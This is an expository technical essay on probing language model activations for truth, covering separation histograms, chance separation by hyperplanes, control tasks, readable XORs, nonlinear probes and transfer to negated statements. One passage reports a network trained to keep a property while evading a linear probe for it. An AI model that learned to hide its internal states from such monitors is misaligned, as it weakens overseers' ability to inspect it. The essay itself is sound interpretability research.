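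If a readout is accurate to within a small error ε, the histogram has two narrow clumps, one within ε of 0 and the other within ε of 1. Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with clusters whose spread along the readout vector is small compared with the margin between them.

At D = 8, the vector (1, −0.75) will usually fail this requirement on a set of several hundred statements. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.125, and the largest error will usually be about three standard deviations, or nearly 0.4. Keeping every error below 0.1 would require a standard deviation of about 0.03, which means a D of about 30. Accuracy on a test set of ordinary size can't distinguish D = 8 from D = 30, because both readouts would probably get every statement right, but their histograms would look quite different.

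### Published plots for truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) published an early density plot in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. The best probe was 83.3% accurate on validation pairs. For that head, they plotted the density of true and false pairs along the probe's direction and a second probe's perpendicular direction, with the density along each direction alone shown in the margins. They describe the two distributions as heavily overlapping. This is consistent with the probe's accuracy, because two equal bell curves that can be told apart with 83.3% accuracy have D ≈ 1.9 and share about a third of their area.

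The second probe also did better than chance, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that truth occupies a subspace instead of a single direction. But a single direction can also produce this result. In the two-property example, truth has only one representation vector, yet the direction perpendicular to the best readout vector still has an AUROC of about 0.75. The best readout vector isn't parallel to the truth vector, so the truth vector has a component along the perpendicular direction.

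Bürger and colleagues' histograms for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which use simpler statements, show much clearer separation. They modelled the change from false to true as the sum of two parts. One part, along a vector t_G, is the same for affirmative and negated statements. The other, along t_P, reverses its sign when a statement contains "not". True statements separate well from false ones along t_G, whether they are affirmative or negated. Along a direction fitted only to affirmative statements, true and false affirmative statements separate with a small overlap, but true and false negated statements don't separate.

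Suppose the change from false to true raises the score by g through the general part and by p through the polarity-sensitive part. The gap between true and false is then g + p for affirmative statements and g − p for negated ones. If g and p are equal, the true and false negated statements lie on top of each other, and if p is larger, they swap sides. The two polarities also needed slightly different thresholds, so their scores were shifted relative to each other.

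Bürger and colleagues drew the plotted statements from the same datasets they used to estimate t_G. But a classifier based on t_G correctly labelled about 94% of statements on topics left out of the fitting, so the separation between true and false statements can't be due only to fitting.

### A gap made of noise

Fitting can create a convincing gap where none exists. Suppose each activation vector has 5,120 independent random entries with variance 1, and 750 vectors are labelled "true" and 750 "false" at random. These sizes roughly match the *cities* dataset in LLaMA-2-13B. Each entry of a class mean has variance 1/750, so each entry of w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ has variance 2/750. Over 5,120 entries, the squared length of w is about 13.7, so its length is about 3.7.

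After scaling w to length 1, the mean scores of the two training classes differ by exactly the original length of w. The scores within each class have a standard deviation of about 1, which gives

D ≈ √(2 × 5,120 / 750) ≈ 3.7

and an apparent accuracy of about 97%. The gap arises because every training item is part of w. A "true" item h contributes h/750, and since h·h is about 5,120, this contribution alone raises the item's score by 5,120/750 ≈ 6.8, or 1.85 after the scaling. Every "false" item moves down by the same amount. New items contributed nothing to w, so both classes centre on the same score and the accuracy is 50%.

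The same calculation applies when the class means really differ. If they are D₀ standard deviations apart, the squared length of w is about D₀² + 13.7. D is then the length of w for the training items and D₀² divided by that length for new items.

| Real D₀ | D on training items | Accuracy on training items | D on new items | Accuracy on new items | Accuracy with the ideal w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
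| 0 | 3.7 | 97% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 98% | 0.95 | 68% | 84% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 99.7% | 2.9 | 93% | 98% |

The histograms of the training items look similar in all three cases. The histogram of new items shows how well this particular w reads out the property, but some other vector could do better.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes difference in means less prone to this problem. The formula for D then uses an effective number of dimensions instead of 5,120. This number is the square of the summed variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For *cities* at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a single direction held 29% of the variance. The effective number is therefore at most 12, and random labels on 558 training statements per class would produce a D of only about 0.2.

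Methods that can exploit directions with little variance don't have this protection. *Complete data piling* occurs when all the training items in a class have exactly the same score. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that directions that produce it exist once the number of dimensions is at least the number of items minus one. With 1,500 items in 5,120 dimensions, a training histogram could therefore consist of two spikes, as it would for a readout with zero error, even if the labels were random.

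Two-dimensional scatter plots are no safer than histograms. *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that, with enough dimensions, data can be projected to resemble any chosen arrangement of points in a plane, provided the points don't all lie on a line. It demonstrates this with 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels.

Using held-out data solves this, and *cross-validation* does so without setting aside a large part of the dataset. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies correct and incorrect answers by diffusion language models, divides the problems into five groups, keeping all attempts at the same problem together. It scores each group's answers with a difference in means fitted to the other four groups. It then reports the best layer's AUROC on these same scores, and acknowledges that it had no further held-out data for choosing the layer.

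Another check is to repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* did for its choice of layer. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) turns this into a formal test of the gap between two groups of projections that refits the linear classifier after every shuffle. In the noise example, nearly all the shuffled values of D would be between 3.6 and 3.8, so an observed 3.7 would be unremarkable, but the 4.2 from a real separation of 2 would be well above that range.

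### Principal component plots

A *principal component* plot avoids this problem by choosing its axes without labels. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and the second is the direction perpendicular to it in which they vary most. Researchers plot each statement's scores on the two components and only then colour the points by truth, so random labels would leave the colours mixed.

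However, the largest variation may have little to do with truth. In the two-property example, the first component is proportional to (2, 1) and holds 79% of the variance. Truth and topic affect the score on this component equally, so false on-topic statements have the same average score as true off-topic ones. No threshold on this component can therefore exceed 75% accuracy. The two groups differ on the second component, so a plot of both axes shows the separation. In a space of thousands of dimensions, truth might not appear in either of the first two components.

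Marks and Tegmark made such plots for LLaMA-2 models. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements within each of their own datasets separated clearly along the top two principal components. They made this possible by designing each dataset so that its statements differ little apart from truth. For comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", they used only numbers between 51 and 99, because with smaller numbers the top components mostly reflected their size.

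The axes of separation sometimes differed between datasets. The first component of *cities* also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model and in the same direction in the 70B model. In the 7B model, these statements clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". The axes for *cities* and *neg_cities* were opposite in early layers of the 13B model, roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

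Marks and Tegmark explain this with two properties. One is truth, and the other might be a close association between the city and the country, which goes with truth in *cities* and with falsehood in *neg_cities*. If their vectors are perpendicular and have lengths a and b, the changes from false to true in the two datasets are the sum and the difference of these vectors. The cosine between the changes is

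(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

The cosine between the axes is close to −1 when association is much stronger than truth, 0 when they are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth is much stronger. The axes can therefore be perpendicular in the plot even when there is a shared truth vector.

A fitted vector may not transfer even when the axes look aligned. *How High Is 0.6?* lists Marks and Tegmark's accuracies for difference-in-means probes trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". The 13B model's accuracy was 7%, which is consistent with its opposite axes, but the 70B model reached only 55% even though its axes agreed.

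Bürger and colleagues instead used truth labels to prepare the data for principal component analysis. They centred each dataset and averaged the activations for true and false statements separately. For affirmative statements on six topics, the first component explained about 60% of the variance among these averages. It would explain about 17% if the six topics had unrelated directions of equal length, so the topics largely share an axis. But the averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to truth, so the 60% is not a share of the variance in the activations themselves.

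Poulis and colleagues measured that share in 2026. Their plots resemble principal component plots, but the horizontal axis is the truth direction, given by the fitted readout vector. The vertical axis is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and is the only axis chosen without labels. Averaged over nine tasks at layer 25, the two axes capture 34.4% of the variance, of which the truth direction accounts for only 7.5%.

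| Task | Truth direction | Other axis |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Negated cities | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two cities joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

True and false statements can separate visibly along a direction that holds little of the variance. For correct and incorrect sums with one operation, that direction holds 1%, which is still about 40 times the average for a direction in 4,096 dimensions. The truth direction has a similar share in the task of counting among five cities, but Poulis and colleagues describe the true and false statements there as almost indistinguishable. The probe's AUROC on that task was still 0.82. For two equal bell curves, this corresponds to D ≈ 1.3 and a shared area of about one half, so a readout can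 rank statements much better than chance even when the two colours look well mixed.

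## What a high or low score says about the network

A probe's score depends on the network, but also on the number of statements, how researchers split them, and how powerful the probe is. A high score is evidence about the network only if the other factors can't explain it. A low score doesn't prove that the network lacks a property, because the network could represent it in a form that no dot product can read.

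### How much a hyperplane can separate by chance

The gap that difference in means produced from pure noise is one case of a general fact about hyperplanes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts the labellings of n points that a hyperplane through the origin of d-dimensional space can separate:

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

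where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The formula requires the points to be in *general position*, meaning that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. Random points almost certainly satisfy this.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates a given labelling of n points can also pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly gives that point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point's label is forced. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d−1) of the labellings double. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

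The formula gives 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling, when n ≤ d, and exactly half of the labellings when n = 2d. The fraction falls abruptly around n = 2d. In 5,120 dimensions, Orhan's approximation for large n implies that a hyperplane can separate about 99% of the labellings of 10,000 points but fewer than 1% of the labellings of 10,500. An adjustable threshold counts as one extra dimension, so d = 3 for points in a plane. If four points in a plane have no three on a line, a line can separate C(4, 3) = 14 of their 16 labellings.

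*Cities* and *neg_cities* together hold 2,992 statements, so an 80% training split contains about 2,400. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so a hyperplane can separate these training statements perfectly however they are labelled.

Cover calls a new point *ambiguous* if some hyperplanes that separate the training points put it on one side and others put it on the other. When n ≤ d, every new point in general position is ambiguous, even if the training labels are correct. A probe's success on new statements must therefore come from how the activations are arranged and which separating hyperplane the fitting method produces. Cover's analysis includes neither factor, so it doesn't imply that probes will fail on new statements.

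### Related statements and random splits

Testing on held-out statements removes the guarantee of success, but a random split can still bias the score. Suppose a dataset has five true and five false statements that mention India. If all five true ones and three of the false ones are in the training set, the two left for testing are both false, and a probe that has learned to treat "India" as a sign of truth gets both wrong. City names can bias the score in the same way in the *cities* dataset, where each city appears in one true and one false statement. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the city's training label gets the test statement wrong.

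A probe that has learned nothing useful can score below 50% on a balanced dataset if the test statements have near-copies in the training set with the opposite label. Near-copies with the same label raise the score. Putting all the statements about a city in either the training set or the test set removes the effect of the city's name, but removing the effect of the country's name would require splitting the data by country.

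### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A common baseline is the score a probe gets with shuffled labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) computes it ten times and averages the results. When the probe predicts a number, the paper reports one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error with shuffled targets. A value of 0 means the probe did no better than with shuffled targets, and 1 means it made no errors.

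Shuffling the labels can't measure how much of a probe's score on the real labels comes from memorising words that appear in both the training and test sets. If every statement gets its own random label, the test labels have no connection to the training labels, so even a very powerful probe will score about 50%.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test to help tell whether a probe's high accuracy reflects what the network represents or what the probe has memorised. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its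 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can also learn an arbitrary list of labels almost perfectly. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe must also memorise a lot to reach 71.2% on the arbitrary task, which has 45 labels. *Dropout*, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to limit probes' complexity, but it didn't reliably help.

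The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making it easier to tell which word is present.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still presents control tasks as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. A good control should match the shortcut that a probe might take. Mehrafarin and Konstas predicted which activations from a chain of reasoning would correct a model's direct answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could exploit this by detecting only position. They therefore shuffled the real labels among activations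 at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, so they were detecting more than position.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper had ranked it the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy also depends on the representation, because a probe must recognise a word before it can apply a memorised label, and some activations make words easier to recognise than others.

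### The "exclusive or" experiment

These controls all test whether the information is in the activations or in the probe. A 2024 experiment by Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, raises a different problem. Its probes accurately read a property from held-out activations even though the model had no evident reason to compute it.

The property was an *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, some probes followed an XOR, giving a high score to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". Rohin Shah, who worked on that study, suggested that the model would represent such a combination linearly even if it had no obvious use for it. Marks thought this very unlikely and set out to disprove it.

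Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements in *cities* and their negated versions in *neg_cities*, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop in layer 14, fit linear probes on 80% of them and tested the probes on the other 20%. Probes for "Alice", for "not" and for truth all worked. So did probes for the XORs of these features, including "Alice XOR not", which is true of statements that contain exactly one of "Alice" and "not". In every variation he tried, the XOR probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

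The XOR of truth and "not" corresponds to whether the statement pairs the city with its own country, but "Alice XOR not" has no natural meaning that would help a model predict text.

A network that represents "Alice" and "not" along two directions doesn't automatically represent their XOR. If each adds a fixed vector to the activation, the scores of the four kinds of statement under any readout vector satisfy

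score(neither) + score(both) = score(Alice only) + score("not" only)

No threshold can then read the XOR, just as none could read truth if every word contributed a fixed amount to the score. A probe can still get three of the four kinds right by adding the two properties together and setting the threshold at 0.5:

| Name | "not" | Alice XOR "not" | Sum | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | absent | no | 0 | no |
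| Alice | absent | yes | 1 | yes |
| Bob | present | yes | 1 | yes |
| Alice | present | no | 2 | yes (wrong) |

With equal numbers of each kind, this gives an accuracy of 75%, so the baseline for an XOR probe is 75%, not 50%. The AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level, because each "yes" statement scores higher than one kind of "no" statement and lower than the other.

Marks also centred the negated and non-negated statements separately, which prevents a linear probe from reading "not". Probes could still read "Alice XOR not".

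### The scrambled network

The XOR might have been readable simply because thousands of nonlinear operations will compute many combinations of their inputs, even without training. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA-2-13B's parameter matrices, which preserves many of the weights' statistical properties but destroys what the model learned.

Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the scrambled network. This is expected, because a word has the same embedding every time it occurs, even if that embedding is meaningless. The probe for "Alice XOR not" didn't beat 75%. Truth wasn't readable either, and its probe scored well below 50%, probably because the data was balanced and split at random.

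Comparing a probe's scores on a trained network and a scrambled one is useful for features other than XORs. If the probe does equally well on both, training isn't needed to explain its score. In LLaMA-2-13B, a probe for truth does better on the trained network, while a probe for the presence of a particular word does equally well on the scrambled one.

### Why the XOR was readable

The scrambled network is evidence against the idea that the XOR is readable just because the network is large, but it doesn't rule out other accidental causes. One reader of Marks's results passed artificial inputs through ten random layers and found that XORs were unreadable when each property occurred once in the input but became readable when the input contained many copies of each. Trained transformers may store properties more redundantly than the scrambled one does.

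Another proposal is that the model computes one property slightly differently when the other is present. For example, attention heads that carry information about "Alice" may also carry information about "not", and each may get less of the heads' capacity when both are present. The vector for "Alice" would then be v when "not" is absent and v′ when it is present, so the four kinds of activation would violate the equation above by v′ − v. A readout vector along this difference can separate the XOR, however small the difference is, if the noise in that direction is smaller.

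Marks gave the most weight to a related explanation. The model may compute many useful properties that each correlate slightly with some combination of "Alice" and "not", and a probe could add up these weak signals. But he found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy for two arbitrary properties.

Other explanations assume that the model computes XORs because they are useful. Early layers run before it is determined which combinations later layers will use, so they might compute many in advance. XORs with "not" could be especially useful, because negation reverses the truth of a statement. But negation doesn't explain another of Marks's tests, in which random text was followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", and the XOR of the two words was again readable.

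Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, shows in a small network how XORs can become readable as a by-product. The network has one layer of neurons and learned to compute AND for every pair of 100 inputs, of which three are present at a time. Each neuron gives each input a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to whether their weights for the two are both positive (A), positive and negative (B1), negative and positive (B2) or both negative (C). With a constant of 0.05 and a ReLU, and ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond as follows:

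| Inputs present | A | B1 | B2 | C | XOR readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C. Training never rewarded the network for computing XOR, but the four groups respond differently enough that a weighted sum can produce any function of the two inputs. The XOR needs larger weights than a single input does. Its readout vector is about 2.4 times as long in this example, so a probe with a penalty on long vectors will tend to pick out the single input instead. Newgas obtained similar readouts when the first layer's weights stayed random, which agrees with the earlier proof by Hänni and colleagues but not with Marks's result on a scrambled network. Scrambling a deep transformer may leave too much noise.

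The finding may not hold for all models. Another reader ran a similar experiment, which they called preliminary, on an unnamed model with 100,000 Amazon reviews marked "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and for the reviews' sentiment exceeded 90% accuracy, but probes for the XOR reached at most 75%, depending on the layer, as expected if there is no XOR direction. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, others found an XOR probe that beat 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. These results are informal, so it is unclear how common readable XORs are.

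### What this means for probes trained on narrow data

Readable XORs create a problem even when training data have no misleading correlations. If all the training statements begin with "Bob", then "true" and "true XOR Alice" have the same value for every statement, so nothing in the data favours one over the other.

Let truth add a vector u to the activation, let "Alice" add v and let their XOR add c·z, where u, v and z are perpendicular and have length 1. In the training data, true statements have the activation u + c·z and false ones have 0. Difference in means therefore gives w = u + c·z. The scores on the two kinds of data are:

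| Statements | False | True | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (training) | 0 | 1 + c² | 1 + c² |
| Alice (new) | c² | 1 | 1 − c² |

If the XOR is as strong as truth (c = 1), the gap disappears on the new statements and accuracy falls to 50%. If it is half as strong, the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75. The old threshold of 0.625 would still separate true statements from false ones, but the probe would tolerate less noise.

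Evidence from LLaMA-2-13B suggests that many XORs are weak. "Not" was visible along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth or seventh. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements also worked well on the "Bob" statements. A probe trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it, as one would expect if the association between city and country (the XOR of truth and "not") is itself a strong property.

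Making the training data more varied helps only with the properties that researchers think to vary. Ten properties have 45 pairwise XORs, and 1,013 XORs of two or more properties. Shah expects the larger combinations to be much weaker, so far fewer may matter.

XORs also make it easier for a probe to rely on simple word patterns. In a movie-review task like those of Burns and colleagues, a review containing "awesome" is probably favourable, so the combination of that word with the label "positive" or "negative" is a clue to whether the label is correct. A probe could add up many such clues and score well even if the model has no general representation of truth.

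### Properties that a dot product can't read

A low score can also mislead, because a linear readout can miss information that the activations contain. If a network had only the two dimensions "Alice" and "not", its activations would occupy the four corners of a square. An activation's position would determine the XOR of the two, but no line could separate the corners where the XOR is true from those where it is false. There are 16 ways to label the four corners true or false, and a line can produce all of them except XOR and its opposite. The textbook chapter *Linear Separability* uses AND and XOR as its standard examples of properties that a line can and can't separate.

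A curved boundary solves this. If a point's coordinates x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This expression is a weighted sum of the coordinates if we add the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate.

Some properties of a language model's representation can be linearly readable while others aren't. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B place the days of the week in order around a circle. They fitted a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of each day's angle. The plane of the circle is therefore linearly accessible, and they agree that the representation is linear in this wider sense. But a single dot product can't recover the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, because Sunday lies next to Monday on the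 circle.

A linear readout can answer some yes-or-no questions about the days but not others. In an ideal circle, a readout vector pointing at Monday gives it a score of 1 and its neighbours Tuesday and Sunday a score of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. A line can also separate the weekend or any other run of consecutive days, but it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the rest. Of the 128 ways to divide the seven days into two labelled groups, a line can produce 44, as Cover's formula predicts. A failed probe for one property of the days would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the days.

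### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

To find out whether a property is present but not linearly readable, researchers fit a small nonlinear probe to the same activations. A puzzle from 2026 shows how this works. It supplies a small network that detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food, a colour or a country. The network gets each of them right more than 95% of the time, so the information must pass through every layer. A solver of the puzzle fitted linear and nonlinear probes to a middle layer with 64 dimensions:

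| Property | Linear AUROC | Nonlinear AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Country | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| The other six | 0.995 or more | 0.995 or more |

The large difference for countries shows that a linear probe misses the property, but it doesn't show how the network stores it. The solver first checked whether "country" was a combination of two other properties, but none of 63 combinations, including XORs, matched the label more than 51.2% of the time. A probe that used squares and products of the eight largest principal components reached 0.973. Almost all of its success came from one direction, which had a cosine of 0.87 with the readout vector for food.

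The network was using a single direction for both properties. The sign of the score shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. For illustration, suppose the scores are as follows:

| | No food | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Country | −1 | 1 |
| No country | −2 | 2 |

A threshold at zero on the food score detects food perfectly. Texts with and without a country have the same average food score, so no threshold on it detects countries well, but the squared score does. In the actual network, the squared food score alone predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976. The two properties were almost exactly independent in the data, so a correlation between them doesn't explain this result. A histogram of the food scores coloured by "country" would have shown the pattern, with one colour in the middle and the other on both sides.

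The solver also trained a network to defeat a linear probe for countries while still detecting countries. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.519, while the nonlinear probe's stayed at 0.974. Linear probes are therefore a weak safeguard if training rewards a network at all for evading them.

### When both probes fail

Low scores from both probes still don't prove the property is absent. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. A GRU reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a single running vector. Small GRUs gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and used the vector's length to record its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion* representation because the network has to remove the outermost layer to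 read the next one.

A one-dimensional version with two symbols, +1 and −1, shows the difficulty. Let h be the first symbol plus 0.4 times the second:

| First symbol | Second symbol | h |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 |

The sign of h gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates between its two values as h increases, so no single threshold on h can recover it. Subtracting the first symbol from h leaves −0.4 or 0.4, and the sign of that remainder gives the second symbol.

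The GRUs with 64 dimensions repeated 97% of the sequences correctly. A linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences from the running vector and an ordinary nonlinear probe 4%, but a probe designed to extract one symbol at a time recovered 97%. In GRUs with 1,024 dimensions, the linear probe reached 99%. Csordás and colleagues didn't look for onion representations in transformers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that linear probes could read nearly every position in plain recurrent networks, but did worse at some positions in GRUs and similar gated networks.

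### Whether the probe does the work itself

Stronger probes are harder to interpret because they can compute a property that the network never computed. For example, a probe that encodes the relevant geography could use the word embeddings of "The city of Paris is in Japan" to work out that the statement is false. More generally, Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A high nonlinear score would then show only that the input determines the answer, which we already knew.

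Even modest nonlinearity lets a probe fit many more labellings. A probe that uses every square and pairwise product of 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million weights. Cover's formula also applies to these curved boundaries, so the probe can fit any labelling of up to 8.4 million statements if the points are in general position in the enlarged space. The puzzle's solver first reduced the activations to eight principal components, which left only 45 weights, including the constant.

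*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that researchers should ask which nonlinear probes are principled, instead of whether to use them. It proposes that changing the coordinates of the activations shouldn't change what a family of probes can express. Probes that use all squares and products of the activation entries meet this condition, but probes that use only the squares don't, because rotating the coordinates introduces products. The condition removes an arbitrary choice but doesn't limit the probe's power, so researchers still need controls.

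In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control task to identify false positives. Small nonlinear probes predicted the answers to simple tasks from a language model's activations. When the task was to name an object's colour, the correct answer was among the probes' ten best guesses more than 82% of the time. The control task showed that the probes relied on how common each answer was, and Nadaf rejected all six of these results.

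Controls can also show whether the extra power of a nonlinear probe improves selectivity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the selectivity of linear and nonlinear probes for a word's dictionary form and its grammatical ending in modern language models. In English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, the nonlinear probes were usually no more selective than the linear ones, and often less. In Turkish, they were more selective for several families of models, especially for the dictionary form.

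## Whether one truth direction works on other statements

A readout vector w that separates true statements about cities from false ones may track truth, or some other property that correlates with truth in that dataset. To distinguish these, researchers use a *transfer test*, in which they fit w on one dataset, freeze it, and use it to score the statements in another. If the new dataset reverses the correlation, as *neg_cities* does for the association between a city and its country, a vector that tracks only that association will rank false statements above true ones.

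Most of these studies report AUROC, so they test whether the order of the scores carries over, not whether the old threshold does. A low AUROC could mean that the vector tracked the wrong property, that truth changes the new activations in a different direction, or that truth isn't linearly readable there. Researchers can test the last possibility by fitting a fresh probe to the new dataset. If the fresh probe does well and the frozen one doesn't, the information is present but lies along another direction.

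### Statements with "not"

Early results were discouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when Levinstein and Herrmann tried Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark then found that, in LLaMA-2, probes fitted to number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two datasets share few words, so vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, though the probes might have relied on how probable each statement is as text. Probes also transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites, such as *cities* with *neg_cities*. The association between city and country cancels out in a difference in means over both datasets.

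Bürger and colleagues proposed a model with two vectors: a general vector t_G, and a vector t_P that changes sign when a statement is negated. This model accounts for the early failures. If the two vectors are perpendicular and t_P is longer, a difference-in-means readout fitted to affirmative statements ranks true negated statements below false negated ones.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reproduces this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than the one Bürger and colleagues used. A readout fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The false-to-true changes for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415, which would make t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

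The same experiment shows that a search without labels can easily miss the general truth direction. When the data included statements of both polarities, the strongest direction among the differences between true and false statements had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

### How the layer changes the answer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer. Poulis and colleagues repeated the comparison at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model in the original study. They found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth.

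| Layer | Share of truth-related variance, polarity-dependent direction | Share, general direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | the larger of the two |

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of t_P and t_G, the cosine between the affirmative and negated changes is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. A readout fitted to affirmative statements should then rank false negated statements above true ones at layer 7 and do no better than guessing on negated statements at layer 12.

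Probes fitted to *cities* were nearly perfect on held-out *cities* statements from layer 4 onwards. On *neg_cities*, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and worked well only from the middle layers. Accuracy on *cities* didn't show whether a probe would transfer, because it was equally high at layers where the probe transferred and at layers where it reversed. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe almost always ranked false statements above true ones, so the early activations do hold information about the negated statements. The probe is probably detecting the association between city and country.

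The two-dimensional account and the later finding of a mostly general direction are compatible because they describe different depths in the model. Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional pattern as a transitional stage in the model's processing. The axes in Marks and Tegmark's plots for LLaMA-2-13B went through the same transition. For simple factual statements, probe directions also differ between early layers but are similar across late layers.

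The way models process "not" may explain the change in the middle layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention first carries "not" to the word it negates. Attention layers in the middle of the network then pass on a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" favours "solid". A readout before those layers would find the city and the country but not their combination with "not". Zhou and colleagues didn't fit truth probes, so this explanation is only plausible.

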